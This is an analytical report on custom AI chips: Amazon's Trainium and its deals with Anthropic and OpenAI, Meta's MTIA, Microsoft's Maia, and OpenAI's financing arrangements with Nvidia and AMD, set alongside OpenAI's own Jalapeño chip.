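Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip start-up, in January 2015 for a reported $350 million. Annapurna's engineers began with chips for ordinary cloud servers. Their Nitro cards took over networking and storage work from the main processor, and their Graviton processor, announced in 2018, replaced Intel's and AMD's in some servers.

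Amazon's first AI chip, Inferentia, went into service in December 2019. It did only inference, and Amazon claimed that it cut the cost per inference by up to 70% compared with similar GPU servers. In 2020 Amazon moved most of the inference for its voice assistant, Alexa, to Inferentia. It reported that generating speech cost 30% less than on GPUs, which was less than half the maximum saving it had claimed.

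Trainium followed in 2022, and Amazon claimed it cut training costs by up to 50%. Amazon released a second Inferentia in 2023 but then concentrated on Trainium for both training and inference. When Trainium2 became available in December 2024, Amazon claimed 30% to 40% better price-performance than its GPU servers of the time. At 1.3 to 1.4 times as much work per dollar, a job would cost 23% to 29% less.

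| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Trainium4 (planned) | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First available | December 2024 | December 2025 | Second half of 2027 | End of 2026 (target) |
| Peak arithmetic, in petaflops | 1.3 at 8 bits | 2.5 at 8 bits | About 25 at 4 bits | 3.4 at 8 bits, 13.4 at 4 bits |
| High-bandwidth memory | 96 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB | 216 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | About 25 TB/s | 15.4 TB/s |
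| Chips in one tightly linked system | 64 | 144 | 1,152 | 128 |

The Trainium4 figures are Trainium3's multiplied by Amazon's targets of ten times the computing performance, five times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory. Zhidongxi's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场* (2026) reported these targets from AWS's annual conference in December. A year earlier, Amazon had aimed for six times the performance and four times the bandwidth.

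The tenfold figure probably applies to 4-bit arithmetic, as the earlier target did. Trainium3 is no faster at 4 bits than at 8, so 4-bit speed has plenty of room to improve. Decode for a few users is unlikely to become more than about five times as fast per chip, in line with the increase in memory bandwidth.

Jalapeño relies on shared scale factors to make 4-bit numbers precise enough. Trainium4 instead uses trellis coding, which encodes a run of numbers together so that the values available for one number depend on the bits of its neighbours. This allows many more than 16 values without using more bits. *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI* (Diamant, 2026) puts the precision at 98% of the theoretical limit.

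Amazon has also used AI agents in designing the chips. According to Zhidongxi, the agents ran hundreds of experiments in less than a week, work that used to take months, and made one important training circuit 30% more energy-efficient.

Amazon has also returned to a specialized inference chip, Trainium3SR, according to *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 1 December 2026). *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that the chip is for low-latency decode and relies on SRAM, the very fast memory on the chip itself. Zhidongxi reports that it runs Ergo, a model Amazon developed alongside it, at 2,200 tokens a second. Jalapeño's fastest published result is about 1,450 tokens a second on a smaller model, but that figure excludes speculative decoding, which Amazon's may include.

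SRAM takes up a lot of silicon. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so its weights need about 550 GB at 4 bits each, enough to fill the on-chip memory of more than 1,400 of Google's TPU 8i chips. An SRAM-based system needs many chips to hold a model that size, or it has to add slower memory. Amazon can offer such a system to customers who will pay for speed and put everyone else on standard Trainium, whereas OpenAI uses one chip for both groups.

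### Cheaper chips for a landlord

If AWS rented out only Nvidia's chips, much of what its customers paid for AI computing would go to Nvidia. If, for example, a GPU cost AWS $2 an hour to own and run, and rented for $3, AWS would earn $1 an hour. If a Trainium chip did the same work at a cost of $1.20, AWS could rent it out for $2.50. The customer would save 17%, and AWS would earn $1.30 an hour. AWS could also charge less to win customers from other clouds, or charge nearly the GPU price and keep most of the cost savings.

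Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said on the October earnings call that Amazon's own chip gives customers better price-performance and costs Amazon less "because we own it" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). Xie and colleagues apply Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's saying, "your margin is my opportunity", to Nvidia and other chip sellers.

Amazon estimates that customers saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter by using Trainium and Graviton, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In July, Amazon said its custom chips were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $25 billion a year, or about $6.3 billion a quarter. If customers paid about that much and would otherwise have paid $2 billion more, they saved roughly 24%. The true percentage is probably lower, because revenue was growing quickly. The estimate covers ordinary processors as well as AI chips.

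In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) independently tested Trainium3 for SemiAnalysis on AgentX, a benchmark that replays real coding-agent sessions. Trainium3 did more work per dollar than every other accelerator except Nvidia's Rubin, at every speed per user. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) puts the largest advantage over GB300 at 2.28 times. GB300 produced its first token sooner, so users would wait less time for a reply to begin.

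Part of Trainium3's advantage comes from Amazon's cheap supply chain and part from the chip's design. Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 can use its full memory bandwidth even when it moves data in small pieces, which Nvidia's GPUs cannot do.

These results use the total cost of owning the hardware, which Amazon pays. A company that rents Trainium saves only as much as AWS passes on in its prices. Without AgentX results for Jalapeño, the test does not show which of the two chips is cheaper to run.

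### Anthropic and Project Rainier

Anthropic was the customer Trainium needed as a new accelerator, large enough to fill data centres and skilled enough to work around immature software. In December 2024 Amazon announced Project Rainier, a group of American data centres filled with Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. One of them is an $11 billion campus near New Carlisle, Indiana. In October 2025 Amazon said that Rainier was running with nearly 500,000 chips, and that Anthropic would be using more than a million Trainium2 chips, inside and outside the project, by the end of the year.

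Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to answer customers' requests and to produce rollouts for reinforcement learning, according to *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026). Rollouts are a model's repeated attempts at a task. A scoring system grades them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing rollouts is inference, and most of it is decode.

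Trainium2 suits decode. With 16-bit numbers, it can do about 230 operations per byte fetched from memory, compared with the H100's 300, so it leaves less of its arithmetic capacity idle.

Anthropic's engineers write kernels for Trainium and have contributed to Neuron, AWS's software for the chip. Anthropic said in November 2024 that they were also working with Annapurna on future generations, and SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Anthropic was closely involved in design decisions. The companies have not said which features came from Anthropic, so it is hard to judge how much Anthropic influenced the design.

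OpenAI wants Jalapeño partly so that it has a chip designed with its models in mind. Anthropic gets the same benefit from Trainium without running a chip programme, but Amazon owns the design and can rent the chips to Anthropic's competitors, as it now does to OpenAI.

Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic. By the end of July 2026 it had committed up to $33 billion and paid $18 billion, according to Zhang in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. In an agreement announced in April, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years and secured up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. This commitment gives Amazon the confidence to order chips years ahead, but a serious setback at Anthropic would reduce the value of Amazon's stake and leave it with idle data centres. Anthropic also has other options, since it leases large numbers of Google's TPUs.

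### Revenue, volume and sales outside AWS

Amazon does not report Trainium's revenue separately. Its custom chips together had an annual revenue run rate of more than $25 billion, growing at triple-digit percentages, according to *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026). That was about 15% of AWS's revenue at the time. In the third quarter, customers' spending commitments for Trainium and Graviton were more than 20 times as large as a year earlier, according to Wallstreetcn.

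In February 2026 Amazon said it had installed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. By October AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.25 million a year, including Nvidia chips.

According to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026), AWS plans to add two million Nvidia GPUs over the next two years to what it calls the world's largest fleet of them. If AWS kept adding accelerators at its October pace, and a million a year were Nvidia GPUs, around 1.25 million a year would be Trainium chips and other accelerators. By this rough estimate, Amazon's own chips could make up about half of its new accelerators. They would provide a smaller share of the new computing power, because an Nvidia GPU generally does much more work than a Trainium3 chip.

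So far, customers can use Trainium only through AWS. Jassy said in July that Amazon might sell it to data centres it does not operate, and in October that it intended to do so by the end of 2027. A reorganization in December 2025 prepared Amazon for such sales by moving Annapurna into a separate organization under Peter DeSantis, who reports directly to Jassy. Xie and colleagues say its profits and losses are separate from those of AWS.

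AWS is short of capacity, and *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy expected demand to exceed supply through 2027. The effect of selling chips to others during the shortage depends on its cause. If buildings and power are the limit, outside sales let Amazon earn money from chips it has no room for. If memory or factory capacity is the limit, each chip sold is one fewer for AWS to rent out.

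Xie and colleagues expect the first outside sales to be of Trainium3. If those sales don't begin until the end of 2027, buyers could get a two-year-old chip just as AWS introduces Trainium4. A low price might make up for that, especially for inference.

### OpenAI's agreement with Amazon

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI signs a $38 billion agreement with AWS for computing capacity, centred on Nvidia's chips |
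| 27 February 2026 | The companies expand it by $100 billion over eight years, including about 2 gigawatts of Trainium, and Amazon agrees to invest $50 billion in OpenAI |
| First quarter of 2026 | Amazon invests the first $15 billion |
| April 2026 | OpenAI renegotiates its cloud contract with Microsoft |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Amazon invests another $13.7 billion |
| July 2026 | Amazon invests the remaining $21.3 billion |
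| Second half of 2027 | Amazon plans to launch Trainium4 |

OpenAI (2026) said in February that its commitment covers both Trainium3 and Trainium4. The $100 billion is for AWS services in general, and the companies did not say how much of it is for Trainium. The full amount averages $12.5 billion a year.

Two gigawatts is more than the 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño that Broadcom has contracted to deliver in 2027, and it is a fifth of the 10 gigawatts OpenAI plans to deploy by the end of 2029.

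Amazon was to pay the last $35 billion of its investment only after certain conditions were met. Zhang, citing the Financial Times, identifies these as OpenAI going public or achieving a major AI breakthrough. Neither had happened when Amazon paid in full. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft seems to have mattered more. It gave Microsoft almost exclusive rights to provide OpenAI's cloud services, and Microsoft had considered legal action over the Amazon agreement. The April renegotiation removed that obstacle, and Amazon then agreed to pay the rest. The instalments in the table come from Amazon's quarterly filing, as reported in TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*.

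Amazon now owns about 5% of OpenAI. Lee (2026), in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*, describes the investment as trading capital for AI computing demand and cloud growth. The $50 billion would cover four years of OpenAI's added spending at AWS, so OpenAI will probably pay some of the money back to Amazon for computing.

The rent alone would not repay Amazon, which also needs its OpenAI shares to hold much of their value. AWS's operating margin was 39% in the third quarter, and at that rate $100 billion of sales over eight years would bring in $39 billion of operating profit.

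Neither company appears to have published how much of the 2 gigawatts is in service. The part that depends on Trainium4 cannot arrive before the second half of 2027. The commercial side has moved faster. Companies can use OpenAI's models through Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models, and OpenAI (2026) said on 1 December that its models had grown faster there than any other provider's after less than six months. The two companies also had a jointly developed service in public preview, for agents that keep context across long tasks.

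### Renting Trainium while building Jalapeño

In its February announcement, OpenAI tied the Trainium capacity mainly to demand from AWS customers. The capacity will support the service for long-running agents and Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of agents. AWS is the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier. Many of these customers already keep their data and software at AWS, and using Trainium lets OpenAI reach them without persuading Amazon to install Jalapeño, a competing chip, in its data centres.

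Another reason is timing, since AWS already has Trainium3 in service, while most of the first large order of Jalapeño will arrive late in 2027. Trainium also gives OpenAI a supply of custom chips that does not depend on Broadcom's deliveries. Like Google's TPUs, though, it does little to relieve shortages at TSMC and the memory makers.

By renting Trainium, OpenAI avoids the cost of designing the chip and leaves most of the risk of buying it to Amazon. In exchange, it pays Amazon's margin and has less influence over the next Trainium than over Jalapeño's successor. It also needs a second set of kernels. Codex should make these easier to write, but OpenAI still has to test every important model on both chips.

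The two programmes are compatible as long as OpenAI is short of computing power. If demand were lower than expected, OpenAI would still owe Amazon for its commitment, and it or its investors would have to pay for Jalapeño racks. OpenAI might then have to leave its own chips idle or pay for Trainium capacity it did not need.

The agreement also lets OpenAI compare what the same work costs on Jalapeño and on rented Trainium, and order fewer of its own chips if Amazon's turn out cheaper. This is closer to Friar's plan to own only the layers where ownership brings leverage than to the June promise of a full stack.

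### Other companies' models

AWS has to support models that it did not develop and cannot change. In the third quarter, it added models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot, SpaceX and Z.ai to Bedrock. Jassy expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years, and he expects most customers to use several. Not all of these models need to run on Trainium, but the more that do, the less AWS has to spend on GPUs.

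Training is harder to support than inference because researchers keep trying new model designs, which may use operations that the software does not yet handle well. Chen and Patel write that Trainium used to fall short here, requiring programmers to add special commands to their code and work with an unfamiliar way of running it. AWS now lets them use standard PyTorch, and runs automated quality checks on up to 80,000 processor cores. SemiAnalysis's engineers liked the new software but ran into a couple of bugs, and judged it "nowhere close" to the maturity of CUDA's ecosystem.

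OpenAI can skip most of this work. It has only a few model families to serve, knows about new models months before release, and can adjust a model if an operation is slow on the chip. Being its own first customer also guarantees some demand, whereas AWS has to persuade customers to use Trainium when they could rent Nvidia's chips from AWS instead.

Having to persuade outside customers is a useful test of Trainium, however. When large companies commit billions of dollars to it, that is evidence that it is good value at Amazon's prices, although the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI is weaker because Amazon has invested in both. OpenAI has no outside buyers for Jalapeño, so it has to use its own measurements and public benchmarks to judge whether the chip is worth its cost.

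Amazon has also begun to design models and chips together. It released the weights of its Ergo model in December 2026, so anyone can run it on other hardware. Xie and colleagues call Ergo's architecture very conservative, with no innovations more recent than early 2025, though one of its simpler operations takes somewhat less computation than the usual choice.

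## Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia

Meta and Microsoft both announced accelerators in 2023, a year before OpenAI began hiring its chip team in earnest. In August 2026, Shan and colleagues described the two companies' programmes as "not getting off the ground" and took this as a sign that cheaper hardware alone is not enough for a custom chip to succeed. This description was harsh on Meta, which by then was using hundreds of thousands of its own chips, though mainly for ads and feeds.

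### Chips for ranking and recommendation

MTIA stands for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. *Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a family of chips for the models that rank ads and posts.

A typical recommendation model keeps large tables with a row of numbers for each post, page or advertiser. To predict whether someone will click on an ad, it looks up the rows for things that person has recently viewed, combines them, and passes the result through a fairly small neural network.

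A table with 100 million rows of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number, takes up 25.6 GB. A prediction might use 50 rows scattered across the table, or 12.8 KB in total. Summing the rows takes about 6,300 additions, or one for every two bytes fetched. That is half as much arithmetic per byte as a language model does when it writes an answer for a single user.

Batching doesn't help much with the lookups either. Users of a language model share its weights, but two people on Facebook have usually looked at different things, so the chip has to fetch different rows for each. Most of a large GPU's arithmetic capacity would sit idle during this work, so Meta had good reason to want a smaller, cheaper chip.

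Meta introduced the second version, MTIA 2i, in April 2024 for the ads models on Facebook and Instagram, according to its *Introducing Our Next Generation Infrastructure for AI* (2024). *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper on Meta's kernel-writing software, describes the chip as having 64 processing elements in an 8 × 8 grid, linked by an on-chip network.

In a March 2026 announcement, Meta (2026) called MTIA "much more cost efficient" than general-purpose chips for its intended work, but did not quantify the saving. Duprey (2026), in *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027*, reports a large bank's forecast of the saving. If GPUs for the same work cost at least twice as much as MTIA, as Broadcom's Hock Tan said of his company's accelerators in general, saving $8.5 billion would mean spending at most $8.5 billion on MTIA. At Rasgon's estimate of $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, $8.5 billion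 would buy about three-quarters of a gigawatt.

### The turn to generative AI

Reuters reported in March 2025 that Meta had abandoned an in-house inference chip after it performed poorly in a small trial, and in 2022 had ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead.

In March 2026 Meta announced four new chips. Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference* says Meta developed all of them with Broadcom, and Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026) says it planned to deploy them by the end of 2027. The power ratings below come from Wccftech's *Meta ‘Sprays Out’ Four MTIA AI Chips in Two Years*.

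| Chip | Main work | Rated power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training ranking and recommendation models | 800 W | In production by March 2026 |
| MTIA 400 | General | 1,200 W | Due by the end of 2027 |
| MTIA 450 | Generative AI inference | 1,400 W | In testing in September 2026, with deployment planned for 2027 |
| MTIA 500 | Generative AI inference | 1,700 W | Due by the end of 2027 |

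The MTIA 300 is Meta's first training chip, and the large tables still shape its design. A model with 100 tables like the one above would need 2.56 TB for them, which would fill the memory of twelve MTIA 300s. Each chip would constantly need rows that other chips hold. *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) describes how Meta handles this traffic by building the network interfaces into the chip package and adding separate engines for communication. The compute cores can keep working while these engines move the data.

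The next three chips can run any of Meta's AI work, but Meta plans to use them mainly for generative AI inference. Meta argues, much as OpenAI does for Jalapeño, that most accelerators are built for training the largest models and then used for inference, often at a higher cost than necessary. Meta designed the MTIA 450 and 500 for inference first and treats training as a secondary use.

Meta also says it can release a new chip every six months or less, whereas the industry usually takes one to two years. It does this by reusing modules from one generation in the next and by fitting new chips into existing racks.

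Meta has kept to its schedule reasonably well so far. In July 2026, *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that another MTIA chip was about to enter production. In mid-September, Meta was testing the MTIA 450, code-named Arke, according to *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (The News International, 2026). That chip is not yet serving users, so most of the work on the generative part of the programme is still to be done.

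### What Meta buys from others

The News International reports that Meta wants 14 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2027. Meta's own chips currently account for very little of that. Even if Meta were running 500,000 MTIA chips at 800 W each, the rating of the newer MTIA 300, they would use 400 megawatts, less than 3% of the target.

Nvidia's share is far larger than MTIA's. Rijo mentions MTIA alongside "millions of bought Nvidia GPUs". A rack of 72 GB300s uses 142 kW, so a million GB300s would need about 2 gigawatts.

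These purchases alone do not show that MTIA has failed. Google has a much more mature chip and still rents Nvidia's GPUs from SpaceX, because it needs more computing capacity than it can build. Meta says no single chip can meet all its needs and calls its approach a "portfolio".

Meta's purchases from AMD raise more doubts about MTIA. Shilov (2026), in *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4*, describes a report that Meta will use a special version of AMD's accelerator with a third of the usual memory, optimized for recommendation systems, the work Meta created MTIA to do. If MTIA were plentiful and clearly cheaper for all of that work, Meta would have little reason to ask AMD for such a chip.

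A more favourable explanation is that cutting scarce high-bandwidth memory by two-thirds could make AMD's chip much cheaper, at least for models that fit in 144 GB. Meta may simply want a second source for an enormous workload. It could also use its own chip to demand a better price from AMD, as Friar hopes to do with Jalapeño.

AMD's chips also give Meta an alternative to Nvidia for training. The paper *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) discusses adapting Meta's training systems to AMD's GPUs. Google is a third source, and its TPUs already run in Meta's data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. In early December 2026, Meta was negotiating a five-year lease of another 375 megawatts of TPU capacity.

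Meta expects to release a new MTIA chip every six months, so it would launch about ten generations before the five-year lease ran out. It seems either to expect that MTIA will still leave much of its demand unmet or to want insurance in case the schedule slips.

### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft announced its first accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023. The company wanted it to power its AI assistant Copilot and the Azure service that sells access to OpenAI's models, according to ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator*.

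Microsoft's second-generation Maia chip was late. In June 2025 The Information reported that the chip, then code-named Braga, would be delayed by at least six months, into 2026, because of unexpected design changes, too few staff and high turnover.

Microsoft launched the chip as Maia 200 in January 2026. In *Maia 200* (2026), Microsoft said the chip did 30% more work per dollar than the newest hardware the company was already using, which would make each answer about 23% cheaper. Microsoft also claimed three times the 4-bit speed of Amazon's Trainium3. That comparison favors Maia 200 because Trainium3 is no faster at 4 bits than at 8.

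Maia 200, the MTIA 300 and Jalapeño all have the same amount of high-bandwidth memory. Their memory speeds are very different:

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Time to read the whole memory once |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | 216 GB | 6.1 TB/s | 35 ms |
| Maia 200 | 216 GB | 7 TB/s | 31 ms |
| Jalapeño | 216 GB | 15.4 TB/s | 14 ms |

Maia 200 uses HBM3E, the generation before Jalapeño's HBM4. The delay made the older memory a bigger disadvantage, because Maia 200 would have competed with other HBM3E chips in 2025 but instead arrived only months before the first Rubin systems.

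**OpenAI's models already run on Maia.** Microsoft planned from Maia 200's launch to use the chip for GPT-5.2. By October it was running models from OpenAI, Microsoft and open-source developers in the United States, Europe and Australia, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026). The services mentioned are Microsoft's own, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, so this doesn't show that Maia handles ChatGPT's traffic. Still, a custom inference chip was serving OpenAI's models before Jalapeño went into service.

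Microsoft announced Maia 300 on 12 October 2026 and plans to launch it in 2027. The company plans to make Maia the main hardware for running AI in its own products. *Microsoft Maia 300 chip to reduce dependence on Nvidia* (Kitson, 2026) reports that TSMC will make the main computing parts on its 2-nanometre process and the less demanding parts at 3 nanometres.

Maia 300 differs notably from Jalapeño in its network. It uses one Ethernet network both within and between groups of chips, and moves the KV cache across it from prefill workers to decode workers, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026). OpenAI chose to run prefill and decode on the same chips and avoid the transfer.

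InfoQ also reports that practitioners questioned Microsoft's claim about tokens per watt, and Microsoft's published ratios are hard to reconcile. Microsoft says Maia 300 does 40% more work per watt than leading systems and more than twice as much as Maia 200, which would make Maia 200 less than 70% as efficient as the leading systems. But Microsoft also says Maia 200 does up to 1.7 times as much work per watt as leading GPU systems on AI features in Teams and Copilot. Both claims can be true only if Microsoft used different workloads or different GPUs for the comparisons.

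If the 40% is measured against GB300, it may not be much of an advantage by 2027. Ibarra and colleagues found Rubin about twice as efficient as GB300 at ordinary speeds, and Rubin began shipping in 2026.

### Testing SemiAnalysis's judgement

Meta's figure of hundreds of thousands of chips is from March 2026, five months before Shan and colleagues wrote, and covers inference for ads and ordinary posts in Meta's apps. The programme was plainly well under way for this work. But SemiAnalysis's article is about language models, and the chips Meta designed mainly for those were still to come.

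The judgement about Microsoft was more accurate. Maia 200 had been in service for about half a year, starting in Iowa. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026) noted at the chip's launch that it was unclear when Azure customers could use it. The Straits Times' October account lists the regions and products the chip serves but doesn't give the number of chips.

Microsoft's plans have grown quickly since. In August it was in talks with TSMC about more than 300,000 Maia 300 chips for 2027, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft is ordering 300,000+ Maia 300 AI chips from TSMC* (2026). Two months later the company spoke of "potentially" more than a million that year, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026). A rack of 96 Maia 300s uses about 167 kW, so the two figures translate as follows:

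| Maia 300 chips | Racks | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 3,125 | 0.5 GW |
| 1 million | 10,400 | 1.7 GW |

The larger plan would exceed the 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño that Broadcom has contracted to deliver in 2027. But The Next Web had described a million chips as a longer-term ambition that component shortages could prevent, and said TSMC's advanced packaging capacity was tight through 2027. The October figure is therefore best read as an upper limit.

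Shan and colleagues did not hold OpenAI to quite the same standard. They called Jalapeño "a real high volume ASIC" when OpenAI had only engineering samples and a production schedule for 2027. Microsoft and Meta now have similar schedules and earlier chips in daily use. Jalapeño's real advantage in August was its test results on well-known models, and similar results would make Maia and MTIA look more convincing.

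### Why chip programmes slip

A chip's designers have to guess what it will run two or three years later. Constellation Research's *Meta launches new set of AI chips* quotes Meta as saying that AI models are "evolving faster than traditional chip development cycles". Meta had built its own first chips for recommendation just before generative AI became a priority.

Meta releases new chips frequently to keep up with changes in its models, but this raises its design costs. For example, if a new design cost $500 million and Meta needed 800,000 chips over two years, using a single design would put the design cost at $625 per chip. Using four designs would raise it to $1,375, assuming the last three cost $200 million each because they reused earlier parts. The extra $750 per chip could be worth paying if it saved Meta from installing hundreds of thousands of chips that no longer suited its models.

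OpenAI faces the same problem. It began work on Jalapeño in mid-2024, and most of the chips will arrive at the end of 2027. Shan and colleagues divide recent models into three eras (knowledge, reasoning and agents), each with a different balance between reading prompts, reusing caches and writing answers. OpenAI is protected because the chip can do all these jobs tolerably well and because the company knows early about its own next models. This would help less if a new kind of model needed far more memory per chip, since software cannot add memory.

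Immature software can keep a finished chip from being useful. Meta adapted OpenAI's Triton language to run on MTIA, which *Triton for MTIA* (2026) presents as a way to close the gap between standard AI software and unusual hardware. Meta had to extend the language because MTIA has features that GPUs lack.

Meta also has AI write kernels. According to *KernelEvolve*, language models learn to program Nvidia's GPUs from extensive public code and documentation, but almost none exists for MTIA. Meta therefore built a knowledge base about its chip, which the AI searches while it writes.

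Jalapeño is just as unfamiliar to a model trained on public code. OpenAI is better placed here because it develops the model that writes the kernels, and Codex has already written fast kernels for three open-weight models. But Meta's chips have handled years of live traffic, including odd requests and hardware faults, and Jalapeño has not yet done so.

Staff turnover is especially damaging in chip design because so many decisions depend on one another. An engineer who leaves halfway through may be the only person who knows why a circuit has a certain timing limit, and a successor who changes that limit can cause a fault that appears only months later in the finished chip. The Information's report on Braga suggests that Microsoft had this problem while it was also changing the design.

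OpenAI is exposed to this too. It built its team largely by hiring experienced people from Google, and other companies can hire from OpenAI in the same way. The Next Web reports that Anthropic is now building its own chip team. Working with Broadcom reduces the risk somewhat, since Broadcom's engineers hold much of the knowledge about the physical design. Nusca (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Broadcom’s AI chip has a name* that all the large AI companies with chip programmes use such partners. Meta has spread its work across more of them. Liu (2026), in *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google*, cites industry sources who name Qualcomm and MediaTek alongside Broadcom.

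Low volume can make a custom chip uneconomical even when it works. A $500 million design cost would add about $1,700 to the cost of each Maia 300 if Microsoft ordered 300,000, and $500 if it ordered a million. A company that doubts its chip will order fewer, which makes each one more expensive and strengthens the case for buying GPUs. Microsoft and Meta can always buy GPUs instead, since both are large Nvidia customers.

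OpenAI's planned volume is high enough to avoid this, since the design cost would add only about $500 to each Jalapeño chip due in 2027. If OpenAI stopped at 100 megawatts, or about 80,000 chips, the design cost would add $6,250 per chip to a price of roughly $14,000. That would cancel much of the saving over a GPU, and OpenAI has no outside customers whose orders could raise the volume.

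## What Jalapeño changes in OpenAI's reliance on Nvidia

For years OpenAI used Nvidia's chips for almost all of its training and inference. Shortly before Jalapeño's launch, it began running some inference on chips from the start-up Cerebras, Axios reported. Jalapeño should reduce Nvidia's share of OpenAI's computing further, but OpenAI plans to keep adding Nvidia systems until at least 2030.

### The letter of intent and what followed

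On 22 September 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent with Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt went into service. According to Nvidia, Altman said at the time that "no partner but NVIDIA" could work at that scale and speed.

Spread evenly, the investment would have been $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that 4.25 gigawatts of Nvidia systems bring the company $150 billion to $200 billion, or about $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia would therefore have financed between a fifth and just over a quarter of OpenAI's purchases from it, in exchange for shares.

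The letter was not binding. In November 2025 Nvidia warned in its quarterly report that the investment might not go ahead, and in late January the Wall Street Journal reported that the agreement was frozen, which Huang denied, according to ForkLog. Days later, Wu and Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Huang had said the pledge was "never a commitment."

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a smaller deal in which Nvidia was investing $30 billion and OpenAI would use 3 gigawatts of Rubin systems for inference and 2 gigawatts for training. Tom's Hardware describes the 5 gigawatts as a commitment OpenAI made under the terms of Nvidia's stake. The investment bought Nvidia about 3.6% of OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion before the $110 billion funding round. In March, Huang said a $100 billion investment was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI planned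 to go public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026).

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to help OpenAI lease a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, from SB Energy. Nvidia (2026) announced that OpenAI would lease 8 gigawatts for 20 years, with capacity arriving in phases from 2028. Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 gigawatts and has an option on the rest. The campus will host only Nvidia's systems, so the 300 megawatts of Jalapeño that OpenAI was discussing with SB Energy in December will have to go elsewhere.

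OpenAI needed Nvidia's guarantee because it has no investment-grade credit rating (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*). The guarantee lets lenders rely on Nvidia's credit instead. The companies had discussed a guarantee of about $250 billion, but Nvidia reduced it after its shares fell 5% on the news. The final maximum was $105 billion (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*).

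Nvidia has guaranteed parts of the project's lease and power payments and a specified residual value. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) says that Nvidia agreed to "spend" as much as $105 billion, but Nvidia will pay that much only if the project goes badly. Its exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

If the first generation of hardware in Ohio brought in $150 billion at a gross margin of 71.5%, Nvidia would make about $107 billion in gross profit, slightly more than the entire guarantee. This assumes that OpenAI can pay for the chips, which Nvidia may also help finance. Dina reports that a separate financing agreement could total $350 billion across the whole project.

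*OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) raises the concern that Nvidia is creating artificial demand for its own chips. Nvidia says the Ohio deal is not circular because OpenAI will pay the lease. The direct investment of $30 billion is too small to explain OpenAI's orders. At $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, it pays for less than one of the five gigawatts that OpenAI committed to in February. But the guarantee makes possible a project that lenders might otherwise have refused, and it ties that project to Nvidia's hardware.

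### AMD, Cerebras and the total

AMD took the opposite approach from Nvidia and offered OpenAI shares in itself. In October 2025 the two companies announced a plan for OpenAI to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's accelerators over several generations, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, or right, to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys the chips and AMD's share price reaches targets of up to $600.

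The warrant works like a rebate. If OpenAI earned all the shares and they were worth $600 each, it would receive $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt deployed. AMD's shareholders would bear the cost, because their stakes would shrink. The warrant also makes AMD harder to replace, because OpenAI could fail to earn some of the shares if it used Jalapeño in place of some of the AMD chips.

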